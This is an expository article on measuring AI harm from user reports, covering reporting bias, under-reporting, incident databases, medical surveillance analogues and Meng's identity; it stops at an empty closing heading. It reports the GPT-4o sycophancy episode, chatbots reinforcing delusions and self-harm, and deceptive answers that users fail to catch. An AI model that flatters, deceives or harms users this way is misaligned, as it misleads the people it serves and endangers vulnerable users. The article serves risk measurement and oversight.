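# Estimating AI risk from user-reported incidents: self-selection, reporting bias and when the data can be used

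## What a count of user reports measures

People report AI failures through buttons under chatbot answers, government complaint forms, public databases and social media posts. Companies, regulators and researchers would like to learn from these reports how often AI systems harm people. But because people choose whether to report, a count of reports depends on how many people used a system and how ready they were to complain, as well as on how often the system failed.

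In April 2025 OpenAI had to act on reports of this kind. On Thursday 24 April the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained in public that the new version flattered them whatever they wrote. Some of the examples were funny, but others were alarming. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday the problem was clear, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

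The complaints established that the fault existed, since examples were easy to produce and OpenAI confirmed it. They were also good evidence that the fault was widespread. Dai and colleagues point out that it appeared to affect users of every background and every kind of use, and that many people posted about the *same* problem.

The user reports don't show how often the update harmed anyone. OpenAI published two statements on the withdrawal of the update, and neither gives a number of people harmed. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If ten thousand people had posted a complaint, that would be one for every 50,000 weekly users, which is compatible with harm to almost nobody or to a great many people who never posted. Some posts also didn't describe harm. In one case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells from Bloomberg, a user feigned an eating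 disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them. This is real evidence about the model, but it doesn't add to the count of people harmed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, discusses people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced and says, "I would love to know how often this actually happens."

Another kind of user feedback had pointed the opposite way before the launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI had also used thumbs data as a training signal for the update, and now thinks this probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Anyone who had estimated the risk from thumbs-down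 ratings would have concluded that the update was an improvement.

### The terms and the basic equation

A *report* is one person's account of something an AI system did, sent to a channel or posted in public. An *incident* is one distinct event that meets a written definition, however many reports describe it. If forty people post the same screenshot of one dangerous answer, there are forty reports and one incident. The number of incidents also depends on the definition, so the same posts would yield very different counts for "ChatGPT flattered a user" and "ChatGPT praised a user's decision to stop a prescribed drug".

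*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for the incident to occur. Depending on the question, the unit may be conversations, users, agent runs (tasks that an AI system carries out over many steps) or, for a self-driving car, miles. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. The *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident, once it has occurred, produces at least one report in the data. These quantities fit together in one line:

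expected valid reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

"Valid" means that each incident counts once and that false reports, which describe something that did not happen or does not meet the definition, do not count at all. A raw count contains both kinds of surplus:

raw reports = valid reported incidents + duplicate reports + false reports

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw incident counts from any source mix the same three factors: how likely an incident is to be reported, how much AI is used and how often harm occurs per use.

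The equation gives the expected number of valid incidents in the data, and the actual number varies by chance. If incidents occur and reach the data independently of one another, a month with an expected count of 100 will typically bring about 90 to 110. This variation is small compared with the error from not knowing whether the reporting probability is 1% or 10%, which changes the estimated number of incidents tenfold. When some incidents are more likely than others to be reported, the probability in the equation is the average over all the incidents that occurred. A product with many trivial failures may therefore have a lower reporting probability than a product with a few dramatic ones, even if their users are equally conscientious.

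We can compare two hypothetical products over the same month. Product A is a general chatbot with a flag button under every answer. Product B is a small companion app with a complaint form that users reach through several menus.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 2 million |
| Incident rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
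| Reporting probability | 10% | 1% |
| Valid reported incidents | 100 | 100 |

The counts are equal, but the incident rate of B is 500 times that of A. An analyst who knows the exposure can recover part of this difference, because A has 1 reported incident per million conversations and B has 50. The remaining factor of ten comes from the reporting probability. The analyst can't calculate it from the reports and the exposure, because many pairs of incident rate and reporting probability give the same product. For example, B would also have had 100 reported incidents with an incident rate of 1 in 2,000 and a reporting probability of 10%.

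Duplicates and false reports can distort the comparison further. If A's users also send 60 duplicates and 40 false reports while B's users send none, the raw totals are 200 for A and 100 for B, so A looks twice as dangerous even though it is far safer.

### Where the reports come from

Users submit flags and ratings directly inside a product. The company that receives them knows, or could know, how many there are and how many conversations took place. Outsiders seldom see either number. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws as "incident analogues" that many companies collect. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks liability keeps companies from cataloguing and sharing them as incidents, because a written record of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit.

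Complaints to government agencies also come from users, but only from the few who know that the agency exists and take the time to write. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a database of the US Federal Trade Commission. The complaints concern issues ranging from deceptive practices and poor service to sexual content, so a good part of them would fall outside most definitions of a safety incident. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* drew on complaints to the same agency about ChatGPT, some of them concerning mental illness, at a time when the product had about 700 million weekly users. Individual complaints can be important to read, but so few of them can't be used to measure how often these problems occur.

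The public databases of AI incidents are mostly collections of news. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but most submissions are press articles about events that happened to someone else. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84%. The database's first entries came largely from Google searches in which a research assistant read the relevant links on the first three pages of results. For this reason, the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says the contents should be treated as "public incidents", not as all known incidents.

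The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes its incidents from news articles instead of human submitters. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out those that describe an AI incident or a "hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to one. The OECD was still developing a way to accept open submissions when it published that description. A third collection, AIAAIC, gathers controversies as well as incidents. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

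The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an "incident report" as a source document attached to an incident, so ten newspaper stories about one crash count as ten reports even if no victim reported anything. The database's inclusion rules also exclude most of what users flag. A service outage is excluded even if thousands complain, unless someone documents consequential harm, and a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually classed as an "issue" rather than an incident. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present the counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure and an account of coverage bias.

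The number of reported incidents can be far below the number that occurred. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025, a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database held twelve matching entries for that year, six of them about individual people. The estimate extends OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, which is a large assumption. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the database draws on press reports, which mostly cover cases that ended in physical harm. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still contain only a minute share of these conversations.

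A rising total in these databases may therefore reflect more news coverage rather than more incidents. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids this confusion by describing its results as shifts in the proportion of media coverage.

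Users write social media posts, but a platform's ranking determines which ones people see. Flattery was a good subject for a post because it was easy to demonstrate and often hilarious. A failure that affects a small group, or that takes a page to explain, lacks these advantages. Dai and colleagues report that posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They add that posts can't establish the absolute prevalence of such use without data on actual usage.

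Compulsory reports come from companies. The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents from companies behind "high-risk" systems and from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover a few leading developers and only the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a system. Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. The laws should raise the reporting probability for the events they cover, but they don't change it for the ordinary failures that users complain about.

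### Five uses, from easy to hard

Whether a set of reports is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer. Each use below requires knowing more about the terms of the equation than the one before it.

1. *Showing that a failure exists* requires one report that someone can verify, from a transcript or by repeating the prompt. The self-selection of reporters does no harm here, and even the feigned eating disorder counts, because the claim is only that the model can produce such an answer.

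2. *Finding unknown failures* requires a reporting probability above zero for each kind of failure, and someone who reads the reports and groups them. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its users supplied the finding. VAERS, the US system for reports of side effects after vaccination, has long served this purpose. A failure that users cannot recognise will stay hidden however many reports arrive.

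3. *Comparing groups or products* requires the exposure of each and the ratio of their reporting probabilities. The probabilities themselves may remain unknown. In the invented example it would have been enough to learn that A's users were ten times as likely to report: the 50-fold difference in reported incidents per conversation then becomes the true 500-fold difference in rates.

4. *Following a trend* requires exposure for every period and a reporting probability that stays constant or changes in a known way. Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more robust than absolute figures, on the ground that a stable bias cancels out between periods. They are right about the arithmetic, but stability is a lot to ask. Two products in the same week at least share the same news, whereas over two years the press discovers a topic, the company moves the flag button, and the model behind an unchanged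 brand name becomes a different model.

5. *Estimating an absolute rate* requires the exposure, a count free of duplicates and false reports, and an actual value for the reporting probability. That last number has to come from outside the reports. The most direct source is a random audit, in which staff draw a sample of interactions with known probabilities and check each one for incidents, whether or not anyone reported it.

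The first two uses were enough for the April 2025 decision to roll back the GPT-4o update. The previous version was available and easy to restore, so nobody needed to know how many people the update had harmed. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time on severe mental health crises, in which users seemed to have developed "spiritual delusions" with ChatGPT's help. Many of these cases had gone on for weeks, so the April update could not be the only cause, and rolling it back would not fully solve the problem. A company choosing between several slow and expensive remedies does need to know how many people are affected, and that number could not be estimated from the threads.

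## How incidents go unreported and how false ones get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database, and some incidents drop out at each. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. That record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

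When users report incidents directly, an incident has to pass through five stages to enter the database. The user must notice that something went wrong, attribute it to the AI system, decide to report it and reach a channel that accepts the report. The report must then fall within the database's scope. If half of the remaining incidents drop out at each stage, 0.5⁵ or about 3% of incidents enter the database, which is about 31 out of 1,000.

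Because the losses multiply, modest differences in how often failures pass each stage become large differences in how often they are reported. A failure that passes each stage 70% of the time has a 17% chance of being reported, while one that passes each stage 30% of the time has a 0.24% chance, about seventy times lower. Improving a single stage also has a limited effect. A perfect complaint form, which every willing user found at once, would raise the 3% to only 6%.

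The percentage at each stage has to be a share of the incidents that passed the previous stage. An analyst who multiplies five figures from five separate surveys can get a badly wrong estimate. If half of all users notice failures, half can attribute them, half are willing to report them and so on, multiplying gives 3%. But if the same attentive people make up the half at every stage, half of all incidents pass all five stages.

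### Where the losses occur

Medicine has studied these stages longest. In the survey *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 55 of 132 respondents had never reported a reaction to a drug, and 43 of them said they would have reported one if they had become aware of it. Some may have had no patients with a reaction, but if the others missed reactions that occurred, better forms or reminders would not have helped them.

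Attribution fails when people know they have been harmed but don't know that an AI system was involved. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant knows only that the bank turned them down. People can also know which AI system caused the harm and still have no way to report it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, and the pupils who had used it were unlikely to complain about it.

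Many people who notice problems never report any. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled the answers of several thousand health professionals about medical devices. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from slightly different sets of studies, and results varied greatly between studies. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, a review by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), updated earlier work that had found that under-reporting was strongly related to what professionals know and think about reporting.

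Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet about incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the US-listed companies that had supplied or used the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. The low figure is not very surprising, because such filings only have to cover what matters to investors.

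A report can still fail at the last stage because no category fits the problem. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diagnostic model may perform worse because its patients differ from those in its training data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for reports of device "malfunctions", a term that doesn't fit this gradual decline well.

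### Deception that succeeds and harm that builds slowly

Some failures are almost never reported because users don't notice them. If a chatbot invents a source and the user believes it, the user has nothing to report. Reports of deception therefore come mostly from cases where the user wasn't fooled, or where something later exposed the false claim, as when a judge looks up a citation and finds that the case doesn't exist. If a chatbot wrongly assures a user that a business plan is sound, there is no similar check, or at least none that the user would connect with the chatbot.

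The number of reports can even fall when deception becomes more common. Suppose one version of a system gives 1,000 deceptive answers in a month. Users see through 400 of them and report one in ten of those, or 40. The next version gives 2,000 deceptive answers, but they are more convincing, so users see through only 200 and report 20. Reports have halved, although successful deceptions have tripled from 600 to 1,800.

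Slow harms are also hard to report. Someone who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot has no particular conversation to complain about, and may value the product more as the dependence grows. Jiao and colleagues recount the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of contact with a Character.AI persona. They note that such an exchange can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A case like this is reported because it ended in a death, but people who lose sleep or friendships through their dependence will seldom appear in the data.

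The way databases define an incident can also exclude some harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues therefore expect harms that accumulate over months or years, such as the gradual loss of critical thinking, to be largely missing.

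### Eleven distortions and their traces

The chance that an incident is reported depends on the harm, the person and the timing, so multiplying the number of reports by a single factor can't correct for under-reporting. The table lists the main distortions and the trace an analyst would expect each to leave in the data. The last three add false reports, and publicity often does too.

| Distortion | Mechanism | Effect on the picture | Trace in the data |
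|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | People take more trouble over a serious harm than over an annoyance | Exaggerates the share of serious incidents | Serious cases are more common among reports than in a random audit |
| Novelty | People report what surprises them | Exaggerates new kinds of failure | Reports peak soon after a launch, then fall while use grows |
| Technical skill | Skilled users recognise failures and can document them | Hides failures among inexperienced users | Reports cluster in coding and other expert uses |
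| Language | Forms and editors work mainly in English | Hides harm elsewhere | A language has a far smaller share of reports than of conversations |
| Confidentiality | Contracts or privacy duties stop people from sharing transcripts | Hides failures in law, medicine and business | Heavy professional use produces few reports, or reports without detail |
| Shame | A report would reveal something embarrassing | Hides sexual, psychological and some financial harm | An anonymous channel brings in cases that a named one does not |
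| Publicity | A news story teaches people what to look for and where to complain | Inflates the count after the story | Reports jump, and many concern incidents from before the story |
| Fatigue | People stop reporting a failure that they have come to expect | Hides routine failures | Long-standing users report less than new users of the same version |
| Organised campaigns | A group asks its members to send reports | Inflates the count for its target | Many similarly worded reports arrive within hours |
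| Hoaxes | People fake a screenshot or hide the prompt that produced it | Adds incidents that never happened | The company's logs contain no matching conversation |
| Misread behaviour | The user takes role-play, an ordinary error or their own mistake for something worse | Adds incidents of the wrong kind | The full transcript contradicts the user's account |

Different causes can produce the same pattern in the reports. A falling count may mean that the company fixed the failure or that users got tired of reporting it. A sudden rise may come from a real deterioration, a news story or a campaign. If people respond to a news story by reporting incidents that happened before it, the story has made them more likely to report, since it can't have caused those incidents. To see this, an analyst needs to know when each incident happened as well as when the report arrived.

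Reporting varies by place as well as by language. According to the National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997), reporting rates to the vaccine system VAERS varied substantially between US states, and researchers have found similar differences between neighbourhoods in complaints to city governments. In AIAAIC's records in May 2024, the United States accounted for 424 of 905 AI incidents and India for 21, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Americans may well have used more AI, but India has about four times as many people, so an analyst should be reluctant to attribute the twentyfold gap to use alone.

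### Why a few false reports can swamp the true ones

False reports can matter even when most real incidents go unreported, because they can outnumber the true reports if the incident is rare. For example, a million conversations with an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 contain 100 incidents. If users report 3% of these, the data include three true reports. If one in every 100,000 of the other conversations leads to a false report, that adds about ten more, so about ten of the thirteen reports are false.

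Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so great that even a database which counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm. That seems right for common harms, such as bad answers to people in distress, but it is a less safe assumption for rare and striking behaviour. People who post on X that an AI system schemed against them may be describing role-play, or an ordinary software error that the system later explained in dramatic terms. A handful of such posts could outnumber the real cases.

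People who report honestly can also create false entries. In the FDA data that Babic and colleagues examined, two reports about AI-enabled devices were labelled "death", and both concerned the same brand of blood glucose monitor. In one, the caller later explained that the death had nothing to do with the device. The other contained no indication that the device had played a part. A count by label would therefore include two device-related deaths that the descriptions don't support.

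Researchers can introduce a similar error when they classify incomplete reports. Li and colleagues assumed the worst whenever a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred. For example, they coded a report of a chatbot persuading a user to have a dog put down as though the decision had been wrong and had seriously harmed the user. This is a defensible way to map possible harms, but the resulting counts include unconfirmed harms.

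### How much goes unreported in medicine

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions, for example by following the patients of a hospital or general practice. For each study, they calculated the percentage of these reactions that never reached the official reporting system. The median across the studies was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

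This range matters more for risk estimation than the median does. With 100 reports, the estimate is about 1,700 reactions if the reporting probability is 6%, about 560 if it is 18%, and 5,000 if it is 2%. Half of the results lay outside even that ninefold range. An analyst who applies the 6% figure to a new product therefore learns little about the true number, except that it is probably much higher than the number of reports.

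Reporting rates depend partly on severity. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, estimated the share of cases reported by dividing an event's reporting rate after vaccination by its rate in controlled studies. VAERS had received 68% of the cases of polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of the rashes after the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Headaches may be reported even less often. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* cites 95 headaches in VAERS among 665,000 people vaccinated. Researchers who actively followed 526 vaccinated military personnel also found 95. If headaches were equally common in both groups, VAERS captured fewer than one in a thousand.

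When serious incidents are more likely to be reported than mild ones, they are overrepresented in the data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incidents are serious, and that 68% of serious incidents and 1% of mild ones are reported. The data then contain 68 serious incidents and 99 mild ones, so serious incidents make up 41% of reports but only 1% of all incidents. In 2025, 9.58% of VAERS reports were serious, and *Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization* cautions that this share reflects the sensitivity of the system rather than a high level of harm.

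Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. It also cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Hazell and Shakir's results were similarly mixed. In five general-practice studies, median under-reporting fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions.

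Encouraging people to report also seems to have a large effect. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) estimated the share of anaphylaxis cases (a dangerous allergic reaction) that were reported to VAERS after each of seven vaccines. The share was between 13% and 27% for six of them, with seasonal influenza vaccines at 13%. It was 76% for the vaccine against the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, during which the authorities promoted reporting. If the two kinds of influenza vaccine had caused anaphylaxis equally often, the pandemic vaccine would have looked almost six times as dangerous in the reports.

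Miller and colleagues made the same comparison for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. After the pandemic vaccine, VAERS captured an estimated 55% of cases among men aged 17 to 44 in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. They suggest that military policy on reporting may explain the gap. The estimates rest on five military and eight civilian reports, so they are very imprecise. Their 64% estimate for a human papillomavirus vaccine depends on a single case in the reference population.

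### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA's database of medical device problems, MAUDE, is the closest official equivalent for AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* attributes about 0.5% of the US reports to healthcare facilities and about 0.7% to voluntary reporters. The count therefore depends heavily on what manufacturers learn and how conscientiously they report it.

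Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and an app-based glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 82%. The reports are highly concentrated on either figure, but Babic and colleagues refuse to call the two products unsafe, because nobody knows how often people used them and their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting.

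Much of the information that would help settle the matter is missing. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 73% don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. These gaps were larger than in reports on medical devices in general. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites another set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. It finds no estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare that includes the number of uses.

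A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked up 903 devices in MAUDE and in a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826 of them, including 22 of the 43 devices that had been recalled. The search matched devices by name, so it may have missed some entries, and a recall doesn't always mean that a patient came to harm. The reports that did exist were informative, since 8 of the 16 devices found in both sources had been recalled, against 2.7% of those found in neither.

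Few comparable measurements exist for chatbots. The nearest is from Mengesha and colleagues, who estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2024. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries. Both concerned deaths by suicide, and most of the conversations presumably did not end in one, so the comparison doesn't measure how many *deaths* go unreported. The medical percentages can't substitute for chatbot measurements because the reporting conditions differ. Pressing a flag button takes less effort than filling in a medical form, but the user has no clinical training and may not recognise the failure.

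### What news-based databases can support

What enters the public AI databases depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to include harm that is acute, dramatic and clearly related to AI, and that affects well-resourced English speakers who complain loudly. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after a death may be counted as a new incident. It also picks up articles that describe a general pattern rather than a particular event.

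Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed general articles and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the number of people or conversations harmed rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, one based on an OpenAI statement about users with suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas.

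In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics of the AI Incident Database, so they studied what happened after 962 incidents became public instead of inferring how common each harm is. Only 48 had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or the organisation using the system. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response, even though it was obvious who was responsible.

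This avoids the need for an exposure figure, because the claims are only about the documented incidents. Some selection remains, because a company's public apology can lead to another article, which makes an incident with a response more likely to enter the database. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they found may not represent AI incidents in general.

Li and colleagues are less cautious. They warn that their 499 incidents are probably unrepresentative, but still report how common each type of harm is among them. They find that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. News coverage makes this result more likely, since a faked video of a politician is more newsworthy than a bad answer to a private question. Flags submitted within a product would instead overrepresent harm to users, because only users can submit them. A finding about who suffers most from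 AI should therefore hold in more than one kind of reporting channel before anyone relies on it.

Mengesha and colleagues counter that a stable bias cancels out when periods are compared, but their own case shows how hard it is to know whether the bias was stable. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry per 1.2 million estimated conversations in 2024 and one per 330,000 in 2025. The rate nearly doubled even when only entries about individual people are counted. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase, but lawsuits and press attention could also have made incidents more likely to be reported.

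A comparison can also be valid when the reporting bias varies, if someone has measured how much it varies. In the anaphylaxis study, the capture rate for the six vaccines other than the pandemic one differed by a factor of about two at most. If one of those vaccines had five times as many reports per dose as another, differences in reporting alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. The same fivefold gap between the pandemic vaccine and a seasonal one could have come entirely from differences in readiness to report.

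## Why a larger number of reports does not remove the bias

An estimate based on people's answers can be wrong in two ways. Random error comes from chance in who answers, and collecting a hundred times as many answers makes it about ten times smaller. Selection error arises because the people who answer differ from those who don't, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it if that difference remains.

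Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 0.1% of them suffer a particular harm in a month. The company asks every user whether this happened to them. Harmed users have more reason to reply, so 5% of them do, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Everyone who replies tells the truth.

| | Users | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Not harmed | 99,900,000 | 499,500 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 504,500 |

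Of the 504,500 answers, 5,000 report the harm, which gives a rate of about 0.99%, roughly ten times the true rate. If the company made the prompt more prominent and doubled both response rates, it would have about a million answers and still get 0.99%, because harmed users would still be ten times as likely to reply as the others.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error of such an estimate:

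error = correlation between responding and the outcome × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the outcome

The error is the average among respondents minus the average in the whole population. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, the average is the share of people harmed.

The correlation between responding and having been harmed is calculated across everyone in the population, including those who did not respond. Each person has a value of 1 or 0 for whether they responded and another for whether they were harmed, with 1 meaning yes. The correlation is positive if harmed people are more likely to respond than unharmed people, negative if they are less likely, and zero if both groups are equally likely to respond.

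In the second term, f is the share of the population that responds. The term is zero if everyone responds and grows without limit as f approaches zero. It depends on this share, not on the number of people who respond, so half a million answers from 100 million users are less informative than half a million from one million.

The standard deviation measures how much people differ in the outcome. If everyone had the same outcome, it would be zero and a single answer would be enough. For a harm that affects a share p of users, it is √(p(1 − p)).

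The formula follows from the fact that the error equals the covariance between responding and the outcome, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of responding is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). The derivation does not assume that people respond at random, so the formula holds for any set of answers, provided the answers are correct.

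In the chatbot example, f is 0.5045%, so the second term is about 14.0. The standard deviation is about 0.0316 and the correlation is about 0.020. The product of the three terms is 0.0089, or 0.89 percentage points, which is the gap between 0.99% and 0.1%.

Among 100 million people, a random sample would typically produce a chance correlation of around 0.0001. The correlation of 0.02 in the example would be negligible in most research, but here it is about 200 times as large as random sampling would typically produce.

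### The effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error as the self-selected data. By Meng's identity, the squared error of the self-selected data is the squared correlation × (1 − f)/f × the squared standard deviation. For a random sample of n people from a large population, the mean squared error is the squared standard deviation divided by n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

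effective sample size = f/(1 − f) ÷ correlation²

For the chatbot, this is 0.00507 ÷ 0.000403, or about 13. By this measure, the company's half a million answers give an estimate no more accurate than one from 13 users drawn at random.

Thirteen random users are too few to measure a rare harm, despite this result. About 99% of such samples would contain no harmed user and would put the rate at zero. Most of the remaining samples would put it at 1 in 13, or 7.7%. These occasional huge errors make the mean squared error as large as that of the prompt.

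The measure can also overstate the quality of data that miss the harm altogether. If none of the harmed users had replied, the estimate would be 0% and the effective sample size about 1,000, because 0% is closer to the true 0.1% than 0.99% is. The correlation would be only −0.002, but it cannot be more negative than that when the harm is this rare. Anyone estimating a rare harm should therefore also ask by what *factor* the estimate could be wrong.

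Survey software often shows a different "effective sample size". *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual version, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, adjusts for the precision lost when some answers count more than others. It does not account for remaining selection bias, so it can be in the hundreds of thousands for data that are only as accurate as 13 randomly sampled answers.

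More reports help once the data cover nearly the whole population. Meng compares records that cover 80% of a population with a 1% random sample from which only 60% of people respond. The large dataset is better unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. But user feedback rarely comes near such coverage, and even high coverage can leave a serious error. If every harmed user of the chatbot and half of the others answered, the company would have 50 million answers and an estimate of twice the true rate.

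### A narrow interval around a wrong number

An analyst who treated the 504,500 answers as a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.96% to 1.02%. The true rate of 0.1% is about 64 standard errors below the estimate. The interval depends only on the number of answers and the share that report harm, so it doesn't account for any difference between people who replied and people who didn't.

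More data of the same kind make the interval more misleading, because it narrows around the same wrong estimate. With a billion users and the same response rates, the company would get 5 million answers and an interval of 0.98% to 1.00%, and the truth would lie about 200 standard errors from the estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) quotes the explanation that the usual error bars show only the sampling error when they should show the total error.

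The answers alone can't show how large the correlation is, because they come only from people who responded. Estimating it also requires the true population average, or at least good outside evidence about it. Election results provide that average for polls. From a large survey in 2016, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. In an evenly split electorate where 1% of people answer, this correlation would arise if 0.95% of Trump supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. Meng roughly guessed that all the polls of the final weeks together might have had 2.3 million answers. With that correlation, they would be about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points instead of 0.06.

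*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in a large poll before the 2024 election. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the error in Trump's estimated share stayed within the usual interval. The error tended to fall outside that interval as the samples grew, and it exceeded ten standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

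User reactions to AI systems can produce the same problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample as the others. When the sample covered 5% of all responses, the correlation was 0.029. By Meng's formula, such a sample is worth about 63 random responses, even if it contains half a million. The paper also discusses prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human labels with a model's predictions for the rest. This doesn't remove the bias unless the analyst accounts for the selection, because it estimates the predictions' error from the same unrepresentative sample.

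### The US vaccination surveys

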